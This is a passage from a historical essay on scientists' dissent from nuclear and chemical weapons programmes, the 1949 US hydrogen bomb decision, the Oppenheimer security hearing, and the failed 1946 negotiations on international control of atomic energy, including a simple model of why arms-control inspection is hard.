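He broke with the programme in 1968. The year before, the authorities had refused to let him publish an article on limiting missile defences. He now wrote a long essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West. It circulated in typescript and appeared in the *New York Times* that July, and the authorities ended his access to secret work because of it. He criticised Soviet policy openly from then on, but kept the weapons secrets he knew. The government still gave those secrets as its reason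 for not letting him collect the 1975 Nobel Peace Prize.

Sakharov's standing as a bomb designer gave him a hearing from the head of government, which most dissenters lack. He tried and failed for 13 years to influence policy from inside before he turned to the public.

### Mirzayanov's disclosure

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet nerve agents. Part of his job was to keep foreign spies from detecting traces of its work. He came to object to the institute's pollution. He also saw it as a fraud that Moscow was negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons while the institute was developing a new family of them, later known as Novichok.

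Mirzayanov wrote a first newspaper article in October 1991 and lost his job soon afterwards. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, described the programme in *Moscow News*. Security officers arrested Mirzayanov the following month and held him for about eleven days. Prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets and tried him behind closed doors in early 1994, under rules that were also secret. They dropped the case that March, after protests in Russia and abroad. He later emigrated to the United States.

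Mirzayanov went public after negotiators had finished the treaty's text but while it was still open to criticism. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and, as he had warned, its lists of chemicals for inspection left out Novichok agents, although its general ban covered any poison made as a weapon. Member states added them only in 2019, prompted by an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury the year before.

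His later decision to publish the agents' chemical structures, in a 2008 memoir, is harder to defend, because the 1992 article had already exposed the deception without them. Publishing the structures made the programme harder to deny and might have helped doctors and inspectors, but it also made information about a dangerous weapon available to anyone.

### Theodore Hall

Theodore Hall joined Los Alamos straight from Harvard at 18. In October 1944, on leave in New York, he contacted Soviet officials and offered them information. In a statement published in 1997, he said he had feared what the United States might do with a monopoly on the bomb, especially if a postwar depression brought an aggressive government to power. He acknowledged that he had been young, too sure of himself and mistaken about the Soviet state, but he was not ashamed of what he had done.

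Hall's motive was close to that of some dissenters. Bohr also thought a monopoly was dangerous and wanted the Soviets to know about the bomb, and Sakharov worked on a Soviet weapon partly for the sake of balance. Hall opposed an aim of the programme he worked in and disclosed what he knew, so on a literal reading his conduct counts as internal dissent.

Hall's disclosure is better described as espionage with a dissenter's motive, because he never gave anyone a chance to argue with him. Bohr took his case to Roosevelt and Churchill, and when they rejected it he kept the secret. Mirzayanov told the public, including the officials he was accusing, and stood trial for it. Hall gave the design of a weapon to one rival government, which kept it as secret as the Americans had. He replaced a decision by a few American officials with his own, and the immediate beneficiary was Stalin.

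Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, who defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme, are closer to the line between spying and whistleblowing than Theodore Hall, who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union. They told foreign governments about a programme that was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, whereas Hall had no broken agreement to report.

It is also uncertain whether he achieved his aim, since Moscow was getting the same design from Fuchs. An earlier Soviet bomb may have made American leaders more cautious, but it may also have made Stalin bolder in Korea.

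### What dissent changed

None of the open dissenters stopped the decision they were protesting. The petition reached Washington too late, Los Alamos easily carried on without Rotblat, and Khrushchev resumed testing despite Sakharov's note. Hall may have had the largest direct effect of anyone in this group, which complicates the view that dissenters should use proper channels.

Dissenters influenced later policy mostly through the networks they built. The Chicago scientists already knew how to organise when Congress began to debate atomic energy in the autumn of 1945, and many of them campaigned for civilian control. Rotblat helped start the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control from 1957. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Agreements on testing and missiles had many other causes, and nobody can say how much the conferences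 contributed.

The consequences for the dissenters depended partly on rank. Szilard was too well known to punish easily, and he left physics for biology. The junior signers of his petition had less protection. Dannen found two lists, probably from 1945 and 1946, that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few of the signers worked on weapons after the war, some because they could not get clearance and others because they did not want to. Fame did not always protect dissenters, though: Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, and Sakharov spent almost seven years in internal exile after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan.

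Hall escaped punishment. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but its evidence came from decoded Soviet messages, and the government did not want to reveal in court that it could read them. He became a biophysicist in Cambridge and died in 1999.

These are also the cases that became public. Rotblat's stayed secret for 40 years, and anyone who left a secret laboratory with a similar cover story and kept to it would not appear in the record.

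## Civilian control and the hydrogen bomb decision

The Chicago scientists had failed to stop the bombing of Japan, but they did better in the fight over who would control atomic energy afterwards. In October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which War Department lawyers had drafted for the Interim Committee. It would have put all atomic energy under a part-time commission and allowed serving military officers to sit on it or run its daily business. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

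Groves, Bush and Conant told Congress that the commission needed sweeping powers to prevent misuse. Atomic Archive reports that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge did not. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes their campaign, in which they argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that strict secrecy would damage science, and that atomic weapons needed international control. By the end of October the four main Manhattan Project sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

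Truman dropped the bill before the end of November. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a new senator from Connecticut, introduced another bill, which denied the military control of atomic energy and promised to share scientific information. Groves thought it too weak on security and objected to civilians having custody of the bombs. Congress passed it in July 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act.

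The scientists got civilian control but lost on secrecy. After news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in February 1946, Congress replaced the section of McMahon's bill on sharing information with the Restricted Data rule, which carried harsher penalties than the May-Johnson bill the scientists had defeated. The two bills also differed less on military control than the scientists' campaign suggested. A president could have filled the May-Johnson commission with civilians, and the McMahon Act gave military officers a formal voice through a Military Liaison Committee.

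### What each body could see and decide

The law divided knowledge and authority among several bodies.

| Body | What it could see | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission: five full-time civilians | The whole programme | Research, production and most weapons development |
| General Advisory Committee: nine scientists and engineers | The technical secrets | Nothing, but it advised the commission |
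| Military Liaison Committee: officers | Military uses of atomic energy | Nothing, but it could appeal through the service secretaries to the president |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy: nine senators and nine representatives | Whatever the commission told it, which by law meant keeping it fully informed | Legislation, and whom to question in closed hearings |
| The president | Anything he asked for | How much material to produce, and when the armed forces got weapons |

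The advisers had more power in practice than the table suggests. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that their technical advice had almost always been decisive. People outside these bodies knew very little. George Kennan, the State Department's chief policy planner, helped advise on the hydrogen bomb without knowing how many atomic bombs the country had, and he never asked.

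The system's hardest test came in September 1949, when Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Until then the hydrogen bomb, which insiders called the Super, had been a minor project. Teller later recalled that only three senior physicists had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a combined eleven months. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests that Truman first heard of the Super in October 1949.

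### The advisers say no

On 5 October Commissioner Lewis Strauss asked his colleagues for a programme as big as the Manhattan Project if necessary. The commission consulted the General Advisory Committee, which met on 29 and 30 October, chaired by Oppenheimer. Glenn Seaborg, who was in Europe, had written to Oppenheimer that he could not bring himself to oppose the work.

All eight members present advised against an all-out effort to develop the Super, but they supported other work on nuclear weapons. In its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended producing more bomb material, adapting atomic bombs for battlefield use and testing whether a little fusion could make fission bombs more efficient. Its members gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but thought that only a full test could show whether it worked. They expected it to be hundreds of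 times as powerful as existing bombs, and saw no limit to its power except the difficulty of delivering it.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to promise never to build a hydrogen bomb. They argued that using one would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, so it "might become a weapon of genocide". They also thought it was unnecessary, because if the Soviet Union built one and used it, the United States could do comparable damage with its large stock of atomic bombs. In their view, building the bomb would not stop the Soviets from building their own, but holding back might set an example that limited how destructive war became.

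Fermi and Rabi wrote separately from the majority and used stronger language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they attached a condition to their advice, that the president should invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries would very probably detect a test, and the United States would still have its atomic bombs if someone cheated. In 1954 Fermi said that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (quoted in Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

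*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer and Fermi had supported the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945 and supported research on it again from 1947. Nine days before signing the report, Oppenheimer told Conant that it "would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Conant was the firmest opponent, and Galison and Bernstein think he freed others to say what they felt. Bundy suspects that disgust at the other side's lobbying also led Oppenheimer to oppose the Super more strongly than his arguments justified.

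### The case for building it

Supporters of the Super lobbied energetically. Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez met Teller at Los Alamos on 7 October, and three days later they were in Washington telling McMahon that the Soviets might be ahead. They cited the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa's expertise in the light elements a Super would need, but Kapitsa had left the Soviet bomb project in 1945 after quarrelling with Beria, and had since lost his institute. Teller warned Los Alamos that the American position would be hopeless if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first.

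The five commissioners sent their divided views to Truman on 9 November. David Lilienthal, the chairman, and two others advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. In *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President*, Lilienthal (1949) argued that Americans already relied too much on atomic weapons as a cheap answer to their security problems. Henry Smyth, who wrote the 1945 report on the atomic bomb, added that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about international control, then build the hydrogen bomb if that failed.

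Two weeks later, Strauss (1949) set out his own reasons in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He wrote that the Soviets could probably build the weapon and might have started years earlier. He did not expect moral arguments to restrain "a government of atheists". He thought the Soviets would not believe an American promise to renounce the bomb, and that if the United States later changed its mind, the announcement might look like a threat.

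McMahon, who had sponsored the law on civilian control, wrote the longest case for the hydrogen bomb. In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, he accused the advisers of contradicting themselves. He asked why they objected so strongly to the Super if it would add little to American power, and how ordinary atomic bombs could be an adequate answer to it if it was a wholly new kind of weapon. He calculated that it would take about 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might. He also saw no moral difference between one big explosion and many small ones that did the same damage.

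The advisers' partial answer was that very few Soviet targets were big enough to need a Super. McMahon accepted that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles. A far more destructive weapon might therefore not be much more useful. But this argument depended on having enough atomic bombs and being able to deliver them after an attack, which McMahon doubted.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the secretary of defense on 23 November that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb. They thought that American restraint would not stop others from developing it, and that military considerations decisively outweighed any moral objections. Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", but the pressure had begun with civilians, and the chiefs did not ask for a crash programme.

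None of these people knew what the Soviets were doing. They reasoned from what Soviet scientists could probably do, and from the recent shock of having underestimated them.

### Who decided, and what the public knew

Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. The committee met only twice, because Lilienthal and Johnson disagreed so bitterly that Acheson preferred to deal with them separately. By 19 January 1950 Truman had told Acheson that the chiefs' paper made good sense. On 31 January, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes, the three brought him a recommendation to go ahead, which Lilienthal had signed despite his doubts. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. When all three nodded, he said there was no choice.

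Most Americans had known nothing about the question until that month. Senator Edwin Johnson, who had given his name to the May-Johnson bill, let the secret slip on television on 1 November, but no newspaper pursued the story for nearly three weeks. Detailed articles appeared only in mid-January. Truman was furious and hurried to decide before a public debate could start. TIME reported just before the announcement that Truman considered the decision his alone.

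Many of Truman's advisers had asked him for more openness. All five commissioners told him that public discussion was necessary and desirable, and that a general account would reveal no secrets. The General Advisory Committee wanted to declassify enough for a public statement, and McMahon wanted Truman to explain the weapon to the United Nations. But the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep any decision about the weapon at the highest level of secrecy, and until the decision was made, Truman's approach was closer to theirs. The scientists had also helped keep the matter quiet. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which often criticised secrecy, chose not to print speculation about the hydrogen bomb in case it encouraged the Soviets.

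In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said only that he had told the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons". In a letter to Lilienthal that day, he ordered a study of whether the bomb was feasible and left the study's scale and pace to the commission and the Defense Department (summarised in NonPro Archive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 2023). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

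The public argument started only after the decision. Hans Bethe and eleven other physicists urged the government to promise not to use the bomb first. The Federation of American Scientists called for a new high-level commission on atomic policy, like the one that had produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report on international control in 1946.

### Would restraint have been safe?

Herbert York ran the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, which the government founded in 1952 largely to speed up work on hydrogen bombs. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, as they did. In his scenario, the United States would have detected the test and started a crash programme, with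 better computers and more experimental data than it had in 1950. He then considered two dates for the first Soviet bomb in the megaton range.

| Case | First large American hydrogen bomb test | First large Soviet hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

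In the worst case, the Americans would have been a few months behind. That would have mattered little, because building a large number of weapons after a successful test usually takes years. The United States also had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, and in November 1952 it tested one with a yield of 500 kilotons, probably larger than the Soviet bomb of 1953. York concluded that following the advice would almost certainly not have led to disaster.

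In the most probable case, the Soviets take longer because they have no American test to learn from. York thought fallout from the first American test might have given them useful information. Soviet weapons scientists later said they had failed to collect anything useful and had found the design themselves. If so, that part of the argument is weaker, although knowing that the Americans had succeeded could still have encouraged them.

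Evidence from Russia since York wrote also suggests that the majority's hope of setting an example was unlikely to be fulfilled. Soviet physicists had been studying the hydrogen bomb since about 1946, with some help from Fuchs, and in 1948 the government set up the group that Sakharov joined, so the Soviet work began before Truman's decision. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness, and would have continued its work. This evidence does much less to weaken the argument that the United States could safely have waited, because York had already assumed that the Soviet Union would continue.

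Waiting would have been harder politically. Bundy accepts York's technical case but thinks no president could have escaped severe damage if the Soviets had seemed to get the hydrogen bomb first after a unilateral American promise. He thinks Truman was right on the choice put to him, but objects that nobody developed Fermi and Rabi's proposal into a third option, an agreement by both countries not to test hydrogen bombs. Such an agreement would have allowed theoretical work to continue and required no inspectors on Soviet soil. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain the idea further.

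American analysts recognised the signs of fusion in the Soviet test of 1953, so McMahon had been too pessimistic when he objected that distant instruments might miss them. His stronger objection was that detecting a test would be little comfort if the Soviets were already far ahead. York's timetable suggests that they would not have been, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1949. Stalin might well have refused the agreement anyway. York thought the chance that delay would have led to a successful agreement was much less than even, but worth a small risk.

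### The Oppenheimer hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the Joint Committee's staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information while they investigated. Strauss was now chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. In December its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945, sent Oppenheimer a list of charges.

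Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives, and the false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an attempt to get information for the Soviets. In the last charge, Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, continued to oppose it after Truman's decision and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

A three-man board chaired by Gordon Gray, a former secretary of the Army, heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not cleared to read. The FBI was listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passing reports to Strauss. Robb used the 1949 report to make Oppenheimer look evasive. According to TIME's *National Affairs*, Oppenheimer denied that the committee's opposition had been unqualified and permanent.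 Robb then read out the sentence saying that a Super "should never be produced", and Oppenheimer had to agree that the six signers had opposed the whole programme.

Teller testified that he would feel more secure if public matters were in other hands. Bush objected that the board seemed to be trying a man for his opinions. Rabi thought the procedure unnecessary, because Oppenheimer was only a consultant: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him".

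On 27 May the board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. It found him loyal and discreet with secrets, but also counted his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him. Gray wrote that advisers in this field should be genuinely convinced that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities", a test that Bundy says Eisenhower would have failed.

The commission upheld the board's recommendation by four votes to one on 29 June, with Smyth dissenting, a day before Oppenheimer's contract was due to run out. His advice on the hydrogen bomb had appeared in the charges and in the board's reasoning, but the majority said it played no part in their decision, which they based on his character and associations. Many historians think the advice was a main reason for bringing the case. That is a judgement about motives, but Strauss's long hostility to Oppenheimer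 makes it plausible.

In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary, vacated the 1954 decision because the commission had broken its own rules and used an unfair process. She did not rule on whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance.

### What later advisers learned

Some effects of the case are well documented. Oppenheimer never advised the government on secret matters again. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest, and many physicists shunned Teller for years. By some accounts, Conant's opposition to the bomb also kept him from becoming president of the National Academy of Sciences, but Galison and Bernstein report this cautiously.

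It is much harder to show that the hearing frightened later advisers into silence. An adviser who decided not to object would leave little evidence, so even a large effect could be missing from the archives. But the government did not exclude everyone who had opposed the Super. Rabi replaced Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee in 1952 and kept the post until 1956. After Sputnik, Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Rabi and Bethe both served on it, and Bethe helped make the technical case for a nuclear test ban.

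Rabi, by contrast, later regretted that after giving its advice in 1949, the committee had kept quiet as instructed and left the lobbying to the other side.

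## International control of atomic energy

The scientists who campaigned for civilian control in 1945 also wanted an international authority to take charge of atomic energy, as Bohr had suggested the year before. This was official American policy for part of 1946. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, came to the idea late, taking up Vannevar Bush's plan for control in stages once he saw that the bomb was not making the Soviets easier to deal with. In December 1945 Byrnes went to Moscow, where the Soviet government surprised him by agreeing to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Soviets' one condition, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, was that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The Soviet Union had a veto there, whereas most countries in the General Assembly were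 closer to the United States.

The Americans now needed a proposal. Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, his under secretary, to lead a committee with Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former War Department official. The committee handed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power corporation, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its physicist. The other three were executives from a telephone company, a chemical firm and General Electric. They finished in less than eight weeks, and their plan is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

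### Why inspectors were not enough

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that promises not to build atomic bombs, checked by inspectors, would not work by themselves. Most people who had thought about the problem favoured this approach, and the group had started from it too. Many of the steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what a plant's owners intended. The report cited an estimate that one uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments.

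They also doubted that good scientists would want to be inspectors, a job they compared to serving in a Prohibition squad. Inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind, and could hardly look for a kind of factory they did not know existed. Worst of all, a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, and operate the plants that separated uranium-235 or made plutonium. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that it would recognise a new route to a bomb before anyone else used it. Countries and companies could still do other research, use radioactive materials in medicine and industry, and run small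 reactors and some power stations under licence.

If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, finding a mine would not prove a breach. Breaches would be much easier to recognise if only the authority could mine it, because any other mine would be a breach, whatever its owners said it was for. Barnard and colleagues called such breaches danger signals, and wanted the signals to come early enough for other countries to respond.

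A government could still seize the authority's plants on its own territory, and the consultants did not expect United Nations guards to stop it. They therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one seized its share, the others would have similar plants and could start making bombs too. The consultants thought a country would need two or three years to turn the fuel from a licensed power station into a few weapons. Other countries would have less warning if a production plant were seized, perhaps 12 months according to a later American estimate.

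Hidden work was harder to deal with. The authority might ask the International Court for access to a suspicious site, but the consultants relied mainly on the belief that nobody could hide a whole programme from mine to bomb. The Soviet case gives this belief some support. American officials knew that the Soviet project existed, and in November 1946 their embassy in Moscow called it "gigantic". They badly misjudged when the bomb would be ready, but under the plan the project's existence would have been enough to show a violation.

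Two of the plan's technical assumptions were weaker. Licensed power stations were supposed to run on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought nobody could use in a bomb without difficult further processing. According to the US State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), public questions about denaturing led Groves to convene Manhattan Project scientists within two weeks of the plan's publication. Zaidi and Dafoe say the kind of denaturing the plan needed is not technically possible. The plan also assumed that rich uranium ore was rare. Summerscales reports in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026) that by the 1950s it had proved more abundant, which made controlling every mine unworkable.

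### Baruch, Gromyko and the veto

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to represent the United States on the new commission. Baruch did not want to simply deliver other people's ideas. He kept the proposed international authority but changed some of the terms, and presented the revised plan on 14 June 1946.

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. The treaty would set penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating material for one or seizing the authority's property, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The Department of Energy treats enforcement as Baruch's one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe note that he also gave private companies a larger role in mining and refining, and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first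 step.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons first and leave control until afterwards.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | An international authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them, with more room for private firms | They stay in national hands |
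| Penalties | Left open | Fixed in the treaty | Set by each country's own laws |
| Veto | Left open | No protection for violators | Kept |
| American bombs | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Given up once control is working | Destroyed within three months |

Baruch wanted to remove the veto over punishments because a violator could use it to block its own punishment, and because there would be no time for a long debate. But the only serious punishment for a great power was war, and a UN veto could not prevent other countries from going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore think that the veto was probably worthless strategically. It still mattered politically, because the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes at the United Nations. Giving up the veto would have let a majority friendly to Washington authorise action against it, possibly including an atomic attack. Baruch had provoked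 a dispute over a rule that would have added little to the original plan, in which the danger signals were meant to let other countries act on their own.

### Who would go first

The order of the steps mattered more than the veto, because it determined which country would be in danger if the agreement broke down halfway.

Under the American plan, the authority would first survey and take control of raw materials, then take over production plants, and deal with weapons last. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the United States then backed out, it would have lost very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

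The original consultants had not fixed a date for the United States to stop making bombs and had left most of the timetable to negotiation. They assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This was a good argument in Washington, but the report was public, and readers in Moscow could see that the Soviet Union would be at a disadvantage.

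Gromyko's proposed sequence shifted the risk to the United States, which would have to destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone could reliably check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. If the Soviets cheated, they might end up with the world's only atomic bombs.

Each side could reasonably call the other's plan a trap. A compromise would have required both to take some risk at the same time. The State Department had proposed something like this to the Soviets in December 1945, in a version of Bush's plan that allowed one stage to start before the previous one was complete. The commission's mandate, which the General Assembly adopted in January, instead required each stage to succeed before the next began. Under treaty terms that Columbia Journalism School's *1946* summarises, the commission itself would have judged whether a stage had succeeded, and the United States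 had a large majority there.

### Why the talks failed

At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Some accounts mistakenly place the December vote there. Discussions continued until November 1949, two months after Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test.

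One explanation is that the United States would not give up its monopoly. It was demobilising its army quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe, so American officials saw the bomb as a counterweight they could not surrender without reliable controls. They disagreed about the veto, but according to the Department of Energy they never considered concessions on the authority or the stages. Oppenheimer, a main designer of the original plan, later described Baruch's version as a negotiating position and "not a basis for agreement".

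There is at least as much evidence that Stalin was determined to have a bomb. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The aide concluded that even an American promise to stop making bombs would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection.

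Soviet documents suggest that Moscow was not entirely opposed to verification. The historian David Holloway discusses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov and Beria that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 9 November he approved Molotov's proposal for permanent control with special inspection bodies, set up within the Security Council system.

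The Soviet position did move, at least on paper, but Holloway does not conclude that Stalin expected or wanted an agreement. Stalin was building a bomb and wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from theirs in the meantime, so he needed a reasonable-sounding alternative to Baruch's plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up making a bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This recollection is late, but it connects the two explanations, since each government's refusal gave the other a good reason to refuse.

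Relations between the two countries were also getting worse. In February and March 1946, the Canadian spy case became public, the Soviet Union missed a deadline for withdrawing its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his speech about an iron curtain across Europe. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) lists more conflicts as background to the talks, including the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the Berlin blockade. Those two events happened in 1948, so they help explain why the talks never recovered, but not why the talks had failed by the end of 1946.

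Secrecy left negotiators on both sides short of facts. Barnard and his fellow consultants warned that the commission could not begin its work unless the United States told its members enough to understand the problem and be sure that nothing important was missing, which they thought would mean releasing some secret information. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to a year in a five-year effort to build a bomb. But the consultants admitted that nobody could estimate this reliably without knowing how far a rival had got, and the Soviet Union was keeping its progress secret. Spies had already given Moscow much of what the Americans were hesitating to share. More openness would have made the talks better informed, but it would not have given either government a reason to make the first concession.

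Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments had different expectations and conflicting interests around the world, and they had distrusted each other since early 1945. Removing one obstacle would probably not have produced an agreement. Even if Baruch had given a gentler speech, the governments would still have had to agree on the order of steps, and Stalin's bomb project would have remained an obstacle even if that order had been fairer.

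Zaidi and Dafoe also find that much of the support for international control was cautious or cynical. Byrnes took up the idea when atomic diplomacy was not working. Groves, who in 1945 had wanted the United States to keep its lead, signed the letter that recommended the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. He may have been persuaded, but the plan also let the United States keep its bombs for years. By their account, the American government had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and was negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviets also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American programme. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian who thinks Baruch designed his plan as propaganda, but they also suggest less cynical motives, such as limiting the damage if the Soviets broke the agreement.

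Sceptics like Byrnes can help turn a radical proposal into official policy, and Zaidi and Dafoe think such support may even be essential. But in 1946 their support lasted only while the proposal required little sacrifice.

Zaidi and Dafoe concentrate on the United States because, they caution, historians have written much less about the Soviet side. This gap matters for their main conclusion: if Stalin might have accepted a different offer, the failure was less certain than they suggest. The cables Holloway describes show how Moscow handled the talks, but they do not settle whether Stalin would have accepted a different offer, because the United States never made one.

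### How inspection can endanger the inspected

Even governments that sincerely want an agreement may not find a safe way to check compliance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why with a model of two states, one that might secretly arm and another that wants to be sure the first has not.

An agreement would save both states the cost of an arms race, and the first state can get a share of the savings as a reward for complying. Cheating does not pay if the expected loss from discovery is at least as large as the expected gain. Leaving out a discount for the future, the condition is:

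[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward the cheat would lose, G is the advantage the weapon would bring, and k is the cost of trying. The bracket on the left is the total chance of discovery, because in the model everyone finds out once the weapon exists.

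With the invented values λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the right-hand side is 7, so τ must be at least 0.625. Inspectors could not deter cheating if they would catch an unfinished effort less than 62.5 per cent of the time. This threshold rises with the value of the weapon.

But inspectors also see other things, such as where a country keeps its forces and how weak they are. If inspection reveals too much, a rival may do better by attacking, or by arming against the weaknesses it has found, than by keeping the agreement. This limits how much inspection the inspected state can safely accept. If the limit in the example is 80 per cent, the two states can agree on any level between 62.5 and 80 per cent. If it is 50 per cent, they cannot reach an agreement, although both would be better off with one. In the model, without this danger, some level of inspection would always make an agreement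 possible, however tempting the weapon.

The Soviet Union in 1946 was close to the worst case for inspection. Even a few bombs would have made a great difference to a country that had none, so inspection had to be very thorough. The Americans could not rely on their own intelligence, since they had no satellites and few sources inside the country. The Soviet Union also kept a great deal secret, including the existence of some towns, so an inspector was likely to learn much more than where the uranium was. And because only the United States had atomic bombs, it could have used a list of Soviet mines, reactors and laboratories to choose targets.

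The danger signals in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan were meant to reduce the amount of inspection it needed. But the first job of the international authority it proposed was a worldwide search for uranium, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory at the start, while the United States still had its bombs.

It is less clear that Stalin reasoned this way. Holloway does not report him giving this reason in the cables, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that evidence about internal Soviet discussions is harder to find. The Soviet statement they cite, that inspections might reveal information harmful to security, dates from 1959. In 1946 Stalin also had a secret bomb project to protect. Other states cannot easily tell whether a state refuses inspectors because it is cheating or because it fears for its security.

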